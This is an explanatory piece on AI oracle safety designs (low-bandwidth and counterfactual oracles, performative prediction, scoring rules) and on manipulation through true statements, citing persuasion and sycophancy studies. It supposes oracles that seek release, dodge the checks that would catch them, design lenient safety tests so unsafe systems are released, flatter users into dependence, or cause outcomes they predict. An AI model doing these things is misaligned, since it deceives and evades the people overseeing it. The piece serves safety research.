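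The design can handle some questions that have no agreed measure of success. If people want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They can judge "better" however they like, as long as the oracle can predict their judgement well enough.

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, however, so an answer can help bring about what it predicts. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it may do best by naming the company whose shares will rise most as a result. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore ask only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle announces it.

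### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, does not limit the length of its answers. Suppose people ask it to predict a company's profit next year. After it answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer, which they call an erasure. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits a year, records the real profit and scores the prediction.

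The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a score that is best on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. One such score is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign.

Only erasures count, so the oracle does best by making its expected squared error in those cases as small as possible. That error has two parts:

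E[(*F* − *o*)² | erasure] = variance of *F* given an erasure + (E[*F* | erasure] − *o*)².

Nobody sees *o* in an erasure, so it can't affect the profit, and the oracle can't change the variance. The second part is zero when *o* = E[*F* | erasure], which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as E(*F*|*E*). If the company is equally likely to earn 4 or 8 when nobody reads the prediction, the best answer is 6.

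The oracle gains no reward by writing an answer that persuades people to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero if they read the answer, and an unread answer can't persuade anyone.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this argument with diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. In the diagram for an ordinary share-price predictor, the answer affects the market, and the market affects the reward. The predictor could say that a company will be worthless in a week, frighten investors into bankrupting it, and collect the full reward for accuracy. The diagram for a counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world. The answer affects the copy in which people read it, but the reward depends only on the copy in which nobody does, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

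Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. With no announcement, the companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. An announced prediction changes the profit to

0.7 × (profit without an announcement) + 0.6 × (prediction).

A company due to earn 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once the oracle has announced 6. When a small neural network was trained only on the erased cases, its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on announced ones. The error remains because announcing a prediction changes the profit. In this example, every company that would have earned anything earns 30% more than the network announces, even when the network has learned the unread profits perfectly.

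The announcement would have had to be 10.5 to be right once people had read it, though predictions that allow for their own effect raise other problems. The experiment clearly illustrates the difference between the two kinds of accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the design would restrain a manipulative system, because this network had no means of manipulating anyone.

People sometimes want an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. For example, if it predicts how many people a flood would kill if nobody read the forecast, officials can read it and evacuate the valley. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning should be a self-defeating prophecy.

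### What the hidden answers cost

If the random process hides one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about 100,000 questions and leaves 1,000 askers without an answer. In the flood example, an erasure means the valley gets no warning from the oracle.

People also can't just ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, and that answer could still influence events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. The quality of the answers is then limited by how well the system models a world without them.

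The automatic scorer also limits what people can ask. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works must commit to testing it whenever an erasure occurs, or the answer can't be scored. The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate, because it is the only reader that affects the reward.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either design and acknowledged that their safety limits their use. People can't ask whatever they like, or hold a long conversation to clarify what they mean. Several entrants looked for ways around these limits. Wei Dai suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw its answer. Researchers could then read work similar to what they would have produced, before anyone had done it.

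Another entrant, with the username cousin_it, proposed a more general version. A week after any erasure, people would write the most useful message they could to their past selves, having committed to do so in advance, and the oracle would predict that message. Cousin_it then saw a serious flaw. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message itself, and even an oracle with no bad motives would deliver it. People could extend the oracle's range by passing messages back from week to week, but this would also let in messages from hostile AIs much further in the future.

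The discussion below *Contest* produced a partial remedy, which is to stop using oracles for a week after any erasure of a one-week prediction, so that messages cannot travel back more than one step. Dai also pointed out that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in one where it did not yet exist, and it might not care to do that. The risk may be small. It comes from the length of the answer rather than from dishonesty, so a low-bandwidth oracle would be much less exposed to it.

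### Rewards and motives

Both designs allow for a very clever oracle but rely on an optimistic assumption about what it wants. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it seeks release only because release brings reward, so it loses interest once the reward is gone. An oracle that wanted release for another reason would still use a counterfactual answer to get out, and it could make that answer as long as it needed.

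Paul Christiano objected to this reasoning in the discussion of *Contest*. He argued that it isn't enough to show that manipulation doesn't help a model earn a high reward, because training may produce a model that doesn't try to earn one. In his view, a safety argument should show which model the training process will select.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a reason for doubt. One oracle might care only about its score on the current question, while another might care equally about the scores of all its copies. The two could give almost identical answers throughout training, and gradient descent, the standard method of training a network, doesn't distinguish between them. But the rule of scoring 5-bit answers separately is safe only with the first kind.

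Christiano also doubted that erasures were needed. Developers normally gather data first and then look for the model that best predicts them, so a model's answers cannot have changed the data it is scored on. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that a system trained on independently produced labels keeps answering as if its answers made no difference, even after people start to act on them. Bengio's plan to train the Scientist AI only on a fixed set of past records uses the same idea. This approach is far less burdensome than hiding answers, but it also depends on how training turns out.

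The vetted list physically restricts what the oracle can output, so the restriction holds whatever the oracle's motives, at least for a single question. If the only possible outputs are 32 company names, even an oracle that badly wants to escape can only name one of those companies.

### Reliance that grows with use

Even a channel that is safe on the first day may not stay safe, because people change how they use it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a quantity *ε*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. An answer that encourages dependence, perhaps by flattering the user, raises *ε* by a fraction *η* of the distance left to 1. If reliance does not fade, then

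new *ε* = *ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

The advisor in this model is rewarded for approval, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. In Oberman's example, encouraging dependence lowers approval by 0.1 now but raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Each later round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from encouraging dependence at the start total about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In a session of 16 rounds they total about 0.102, so encouraging dependence becomes the advisor's best strategy. With no limit on the number of rounds, the advisor would encourage dependence for 64 rounds, by which time the user would be following it about 47% of the time.

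A safety check at launch would miss the person's growing reliance on the AI's answers. A natural check is that no single answer can shift the person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every answer would pass, even as reliance grows, because in the model, reliance is defined as the most that one answer can shift behaviour.

Short sessions remove the advisor's incentive, but the calculation assumes that reliance starts at zero in each session. Erasing an oracle's memory does not make its users trust it less. An externally enforced cap on reliance limits later losses, but the general guarantee is weak. Over the horizon in this example, a 1% cap still allows a loss of up to a fifth of the maximum possible value. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice people have already followed.

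Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. The proof shows that a check at launch cannot guarantee safety, but it does not show that real users will lose much. An oracle that optimized only for its score on the current question would have no incentive to encourage dependence, so the argument again depends on whether training can produce such an oracle.

### When a narrow channel is enough

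Restricting the answers an AI can give doesn't make them true. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle whether each of 50 methods for catching dishonest AI is worth developing, and allows only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A dishonest oracle could answer truthfully about the 47 methods that wouldn't catch it and say "undetermined" about the three that would. The laboratory might then drop the three methods it most needed, even though the oracle had sent no hidden message and persuaded nobody of anything false.

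The harm that a lie can do depends less on its length than on what people do with the answer.

| Question | Permitted answers | Worst result of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these 32 vetted projects should we fund this year? | 32 names | The weakest project gets a year's money |
| Which of these 32 approved compounds should we test first? | 32 names | The laboratory loses some time |
| Is this successor AI safe to release? | "Yes", "no", "undetermined" | People release an AI that they cannot stop |

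The last question has the narrowest channel and by far the worst outcome. Restriction can replace honesty when people could accept the worst answer on the list and can score each answer before asking the next question. In the funding example, even a perfect liar can do no more damage in a year than the difference between the best project and the worst, and people would eventually discover that it was no help by comparing its choices with random ones. This is a second partial exception to the claim that oracle plans need honesty first, after answers that people can check for themselves.

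The exception is limited because someone has to draw up the list. One of Armstrong's examples was choosing among a million safety projects, which takes 20 bits. With a safe limit of 5 bits, people would have to cut the million down to 32 themselves, or find a way to verify the choice in four separate steps. Designing something new takes many more bits. Specifying a protein of 100 amino acids takes about 432, so a 5-bit oracle could only choose among proteins that people had already thought of.

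A narrow channel can also block the evidence that would let people check an answer instead of trusting it. Mathematicians could accept Claude's answer on the Riemann hypothesis because it came with a full proof that computers could check. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could only have answered "yes", and they would have had no way to confirm it.

A Research Assistant could do useful work within these limits by ranking experiments that people had designed and were willing to run in any order. It could not safely use the same channel to approve its own successor. The limits restrict a Pivotal Tool even more, because its users want a design they couldn't have produced themselves and would have to widen the channel to receive it. For both uses, restriction only increases the number of questions a dishonest oracle must answer before it can do serious harm. This delay helps if people use it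 to learn how to tell whether the oracle is honest.

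## Predictions that change what they predict

Boxes, narrow channels and outside checks protect people from an oracle that might lie. Even if developers built an honest oracle and no longer needed that protection, people would still act on its predictions, and their actions could change the outcomes it predicted.

A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. If an oracle forecasts a flour shortage, shoppers may rush to buy flour and cause one. If it forecasts a surge in Covid-19, a government may impose social distancing and prevent the surge.

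Social scientists long disagreed about whether a public forecast could be correct when publishing it changes the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that correct public forecasts can exist, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani.

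Suppose an oracle announces a probability *p* that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and let *f*(*p*) be the true probability after the announcement. The announcement is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, in which case *p* is called a fixed point. If people's reactions have no sudden jumps, at least one fixed point exists, because *f*(0) cannot be below 0 and *f*(1) cannot be above 1. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use fixed points as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. An oracle that announces any other number expects the true probability to differ from that number once people have heard it.

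### A bank run with three honest answers

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month and publishes the answer. If the oracle announces 0.2 or less, depositors stay calm and the true chance of failure is 0.05. If it announces 0.6 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.99. Between these values the chance rises in a straight line with a slope of (0.99 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 2.35, so

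*f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 2.35(*p* − 0.2).

The two flat stretches contain the fixed points 0.05 and 0.99. On the slope, setting *f*(*p*) equal to *p* gives 1.35*p* = 0.42, so the third fixed point is about 0.31.

Now suppose developers score the oracle by its squared error, comparing *p* with 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected error is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

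The term (*p* − *f*(*p*))² measures how wrong the announcement is, and it is zero at every fixed point. Only the uncertainty about whether the bank will fail remains, and it is smallest when the bank is almost certain to fail or almost certain to survive.

| Announced probability | True probability once announced | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| About 0.31 | About 0.31 | 0.214 |
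| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

An oracle that minimises its error announces 0.99 and so causes the failure it predicts. It would do this even without any aim of harming the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a small risk of one. The −log *p* penalty used to train language models ranks the three answers in the same order.

All three answers are honest, so requiring honesty does not settle whether the bank will probably survive or almost certainly fail. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the thesis, that an oracle plan needs only honesty.

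For many questions, announcing a prediction does not change the outcome. A compound melts at the same temperature whatever an oracle announces, so much of a Research Assistant's work is unaffected. Users of a Pivotal Tool are more exposed to the problem. They might ask whether a rival project is about to release a dangerous AI, and the rival might hurry if it learned the answer.

### Scoring rules for performative predictions

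In the bank example, the answer with the best score is at least honest. Depositors react the same way to any announcement near 0.99, so the oracle cannot improve its score by announcing a number slightly different from the one it believes. It usually can when small changes in the announcement affect the outcome.

Suppose a town asks an oracle how likely its factory is to close, and announcing a probability *p* makes the true probability *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The only honest answer is 0.4, because *f*(0.4) = 0.4, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the oracle announces 0 instead, the true probability and the expected squared error both fall to 0.2. A squared-error score, which normally rewards honesty, would therefore train the oracle to announce 0 even when it estimates the resulting probability at 0.2.

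*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that such scores can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring answer is almost never a fixed point, whichever standard scoring rule developers use. In a simulation of 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.1 from the true probabilities.

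For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best answer as close to a fixed point as developers like, if developers know a limit on how strongly announcements affect outcomes. But these rules make some errors matter vastly more than others, like paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near a half. A model trained this way might be much worse at predicting probabilities near a half. Every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and no rule can provide the guarantee for three or more outcomes.

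These rules still favour some fixed points over others. One version favours the highest, so the oracle would announce that the bank will fail. The opposite version favours the lowest, and the bank would probably survive. A developer who chose between them for technical reasons would also be deciding what happens to the bank.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest scoring only the part of the error that measures dishonesty, (*p* − *f*(*p*))². All three answers about the bank would then score equally well. But developers do not know *f*(*p*), and they need at least two outcomes under the same forecast to estimate this part of the error without bias. That may be possible for a forecast about hundreds of similar small firms, but not for one about a single bank, which fails only once. An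 oracle with no preference among the three answers would also have to announce one of them.

Another approach adjusts the prediction while holding the outcome fixed. The oracle drafts an answer, works out what the probability would be if it announced that answer, uses the result as its next draft, and repeats. For the bank, drafts that start at 0.30 fall to about 0.29, 0.25, 0.17 and finally 0.05, while drafts that start at 0.32 climb to 0.99. Oesterheld and colleagues think this procedure could be safer, because it ends in an honest answer without searching for the most predictable outcome. But whether the bank survives then depends on a difference of two percentage points in the first draft.

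### Asking about each possible response

People can also change the question. The newspaper could ask how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw less than a tenth of their money, and how likely it is to fail if they withdraw half. If the announcement affects the bank only through withdrawals, it cannot change the answer to either question. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast then always exists, even in cases like the Covid-19 example, where a simple forecast would make itself wrong.

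Ordinary scores can still reward a lie. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with one treatment and 25% with another, and the doctor will choose whichever the oracle rates higher. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, the doctor chooses the better treatment and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses the other one, which halves the patient's chance of recovery but lowers the oracle's expected error to about 0.19. The forecast for the treatment the patient received was correct, and nobody tests the false forecast because the patient never receives the better treatment.

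Boeken and colleagues describe solving this by rewarding the oracle according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. The oracle then has no reason to steer the doctor towards the worse treatment. But this gives the oracle a stake in what happens, and someone has to define a good outcome, which is easy enough for a single illness but much harder for a country's economy.

### Reporting a set of answers

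Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that it is not a fault for predictions to influence outcomes, since people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. The danger is in letting the oracle choose among several self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. An oracle that picks one of them makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make.

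Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, *C*, that satisfies

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

Here *C*′ is any part of the answer that readers might adopt as their own belief, and *f*(*C*′) is the probability that results. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could arise this way. Several sets may qualify, but there is always a smallest one, and requiring the oracle to report it leaves only one possible answer.

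When the answer has to be an interval, the interval is often easy to calculate. Under fairly mild conditions, it lies between the baseline, the probability if the oracle declines to answer, and the fixed point that repeated drafting would reach from there. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.05 when the oracle stays silent, the oracle reports 0.05. If silence makes depositors nervous and the baseline is 0.25, it reports 0.05 to 0.25. With a baseline of 0.40, it reports 0.40 to 0.99.

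The baseline therefore determines which fixed point the answer includes. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes all of them, but for the bank that range would be 0.05 to 0.99, which gives the newspaper very little information. The oracle also can no longer use its influence for good. With a baseline of 0.40, announcing 0.05 would be honest and would probably save the bank, but the rule forbids it.

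The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice differently, by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that once somebody reads the answer, it describes a situation that no longer holds. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.25 when nobody hears a forecast, announcing 0.25 lowers it to about 0.17.

### Separating the prediction from the choice

In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues don't let the predictor choose which prediction to announce. That choice still exists, but it is made outside the predictor, which has no incentive to favor any outcome because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. People can ask the predictor how likely failure is if the oracle announces a probability of 0.05, then ask the same question for 0.99, and each question has a single answer.

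Separate code then looks for a value *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(failure | do(announce *q*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's probability. The "do" tells the predictor to treat the announcement as something people have decided to make, and not as evidence about the state of the bank. If several values qualify, the code chooses among them using criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would mean announcing 0.05. If no value qualifies, the code can announce one that comes close.

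This is the most convincing of the remedies, because auditors can see how the system makes the choice. But the predictor must estimate how people would react to announcements that nobody has made, which is difficult. If depositors are more nervous than predicted, even a prediction of 0.05 could start a run. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but people may react differently when their savings are at stake.

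Heitzig proposes the smallest-set rule as a possible criterion for the outside code. Developers would not have to define harm, but the code would have to release a set of answers instead of the single answer the current design releases.

### Who should choose

Not everyone regards steering as a danger. Perdomo points out that people predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast sharply changes how people react, but that these predictions may be useless. In one example, announcing *p* makes the true probability 0.01 closer to one half than *p*, or puts it just past one half. A forecaster who keeps announcing values very close to one half is almost perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss, whereas announcing 0 or 1 would make the outcome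 predictable with 99% accuracy.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should actively shape events, but in this example the incentive that makes the predictor more accurate also ruins the bank. This conflict is easier to resolve if people decide what the predictor should steer towards. Perdomo's framework allows them to include a desired outcome in the predictor's objective, though they then have to agree on that outcome.

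Choosing 0.05 for the bank involves a judgement of value, though it hardly looks like one because nearly everyone would rather the bank survived. If the bank is hiding losses that will eventually destroy it, a reassuring forecast would protect this month's depositors but harm those who join later. Similarly, if an election forecast has two fixed points that lead to different winners, anyone writing code to prefer the less harmful answer would have to decide which candidate is worse. Heitzig's rule needs no definition of harm, but deciding to leave the result to the baseline is also a judgement of value when a different honest answer would prevent a disaster.

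The choice could go to the person who asked the question, in this case the newspaper's editor. The oracle would privately tell the editor what each announcement would cause, and the editor would decide what to print. This is completely honest, but it gives the editor power over the bank, and the editor may own shares in a competitor. Depositors have a better claim to decide, but consulting them about this particular bank could start the run. They could instead debate a general rule in advance, such as preferring the honest forecast under which depositors lose the least money. A public regulator could then apply the rule without naming a bank beforehand.

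## Manipulation through true answers

An oracle's answer can change what people do even when announcing it cannot change the fact it describes. An oracle that could make 100 true statements about a decision has to choose which ones to make, and that choice can steer the decision.

Suppose a hospital asks an oracle whether to buy a new scanner. The scanner would halve the number of missed tumours, from two per 1,000 patients to one, but it breaks down twice a month, and a cheaper model will come out in the spring. An oracle with the goal of getting the hospital to buy it could stress that the scanner "halves missed tumours" without giving the numbers. It could put the breakdowns on page 40 of its answer and leave out the cheaper model, or mention it the day after the hospital signs the contract. The oracle would believe every sentence it wrote, so it would meet the definition of honesty. If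 the decision were important enough, this would be another counterexample to the claim that an oracle plan needs only honesty.

### Four ways to change someone's mind

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014) use "paltering" to mean the active use of true statements to create a false impression. This differs from both telling falsehoods and staying silent.

| Method | What the oracle tells the hospital | True? | What the oracle aims at |
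|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | "This scanner has never broken down." | No | A false belief |
| Paltering | "No hospital returned one last year." (The contracts forbid returns.) | Yes | A false belief |
| Persuading with good reasons | "You should buy it, because it would find about 20 more tumours a year. Here are the trials." | Yes | A particular decision, for reasons the hospital can check |
| Informing | "It would find about 20 more tumours a year and break down twice a month. A cheaper model comes out in the spring." | Yes | An accurate understanding |

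The political communication researcher Felix Simon makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Persuaders give people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulators bypass that scrutiny by deceiving them.

People who discover that someone has paltered, or misled them with true statements, tend to judge that person by the false impression rather than the literal truth of the words. In the 2016 version of *Artful Paltering*, negotiators who paltered were likely to gain more than truthful ones but also risked deadlock and damage to their reputations. People thought paltering was especially unethical in reply to a direct question, and almost everything an oracle says answers one.

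Informing and persuading are hard to tell apart by their effects. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the AI to persuade, by 11.6 points when they told it only to inform, and by 3.8 points when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it does not show that informing and persuading work equally well. But good evidence can also change people's minds a lot, so a large change of mind is no sign of manipulation.

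### The prosecutor who reports everything

A speaker can steer even a perfectly rational listener who knows what the speaker is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide each case correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask, but must report the full result.

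The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results, guilt or innocence. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it therefore implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a result of guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts.

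| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The one the prosecutor chooses | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without lying or hiding a result. The judge estimates the odds correctly and knows that half of the people convicted are innocent, but makes no more correct decisions than if there had been no investigation.

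Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the original 30%. Here they do, because 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor gains by raising the judge's belief in guilt just enough for a conviction in as many cases as possible. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.3/*t* of cases. That is 60% when *t* is 0.5, but only about 33% when *t* is 0.9. A demanding standard of proof therefore removes most of the prosecutor's advantage.

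An oracle could be in the prosecutor's position if a laboratory let it design the tests for new AI systems. Suppose that 30% of the systems are safe and the laboratory releases any system that is at least 50% likely to be. An oracle that wanted releases could propose a test that every safe system passes and three in seven unsafe ones also pass. It would report each result honestly, and the laboratory would release 60 systems in every 100, half of them unsafe. (A laboratory that released systems on even odds would be reckless, of course, and the formula shows how much it would gain by insisting on 95%.)

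The example assumes that the prosecutor can't hide or alter a result, which is also true of an honest oracle. It also assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons perfectly about it. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, no other way of communicating would gain the prosecutor more against such a judge. But an oracle's users may not know how it chose its tests, so it might be able to steer them further than the prosecutor can steer the judge.

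Other assumptions make the example too pessimistic. The prosecutor controls all the evidence, whereas a laboratory can run its own tests or ask more questions. The judge must also either convict or acquit. If a fund instead gave each project money in proportion to its chance of success, selective testing would not raise the average payment, because it cannot change the average belief. Finally, the prosecutor wants convictions, while an oracle like Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed to have no stake in what people decide.

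### Experiments on persuasive AI

Real listeners do not reason perfectly, and current AI systems are very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, and a control group chatted about a non-political topic.

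The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and canvassers by about 7p.

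Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

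An earlier study with 76,977 participants and 19 models supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

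These two studies give mixed evidence about an oracle that makes only true statements, and neither restricted its models to such statements. If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, an oracle that can state many relevant truths could still be very persuasive. But the loss of accuracy suggests that today's most persuasive models rely partly on falsehoods, perhaps because they run out of true claims that help their case.

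Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to doing so. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking.

| Instruction to the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
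|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Persuade, using only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The rule gave the truth a clear advantage, partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did comply, it kept 64% of its usual effect, and it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. About 6% of its checkable claims were false, so true statements may not account for the whole effect.

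The advantage of truth is also likely to be smaller for an oracle's hardest questions. Most conspiracy theories have plenty of evidence against them, and a model that starts listing facts will soon list some of it. But a question about an untested AI system might have strong evidence on both sides, or very little on either.

Persuasion also tends to fade, though this would not help users who had already acted on an answer. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

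Covert persuasion in everyday use seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The covert chatbot shifted opinion by 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies carry over to the real world.

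This is reassuring about chatbots that people use for other things, but less so about an oracle, because its users raise the subject themselves and are ready to act on the reply. The hospital's conversation about the scanner would get as much attention as the open conversation, but the hospital would not know the oracle's aim, as in the covert one.

### Flattery without a plan

An oracle can mislead people with true statements even if it has no view about what they should believe. Training that rewards people's approval can make a model flatter them, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a flattering chatbot that can report only facts.

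In each of 100 rounds, a perfectly rational user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot then sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer, and reports one of them. If the user's opinion is wrong, a chatbot that picks at random supports it 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot reports a fact that agrees with the user if either does, so it supports the wrong opinion 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who happens to state the wrong opinion early on is therefore likely to get support for it, become more confident and state it more often.

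Some simulated users became 99% sure of the wrong answer, and even when only one reply in ten was flattering, this was significantly more common than with no flattery. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them helped but did not solve the problem. Warned users were misled more often by a chatbot that flattered them using only true statements than by one that could also invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selected true statements show fewer signs of bias.

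*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found a similar effect in an experiment with 557 people. Participants tried to guess a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 satisfy. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". After each guess, an AI gave another example.

Only 8.4% of people found the rule when the AI chose examples that fitted their guesses, compared with 29.5% when it took examples from a random list. Every example in both groups satisfied the rule, so the only difference was how the AI selected them. GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose did no better than the version that deliberately confirmed guesses, as 5.9% of its users found the rule.

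People can look for flattery by asking an oracle the same question from opposite sides. If the hospital asks about the scanner once as a keen buyer and once as a sceptic, a flattering oracle will lean towards buying in the first answer and against it in the second. An oracle that is steering the hospital towards the purchase will lean towards buying both times. But so will an oracle that isn't steering, if the evidence favours buying, so this test is much better at exposing flattery than steering.

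The remedies differ too. Developers can reduce flattery by no longer rewarding approval, and users can reduce it by keeping their opinions out of their questions. Neither step would stop an oracle with its own goal, which might flatter people to make them rely on it more, like the advisor in Oberman's model. In a laboratory where everyone hopes that the next AI is safe, flattery would push them all the same way, so it may be more dangerous there than among people with different opinions, whom it pushes in different directions.

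### Whether candour and balance would be enough

One response is to give the oracle duties of candour and balance as well as honesty. It would have to volunteer information relevant to the decision and give the considerations on each side their proper weight.

American prosecutors already have a limited duty of candour. The Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that they must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite this ruling as a reason to think their example is realistic, because prosecutors must report their results but can choose what to investigate. A duty of candour for oracles would also have to cover that choice. For instance, an oracle that proposed a lenient safety test would have to mention any stricter one it knew of.

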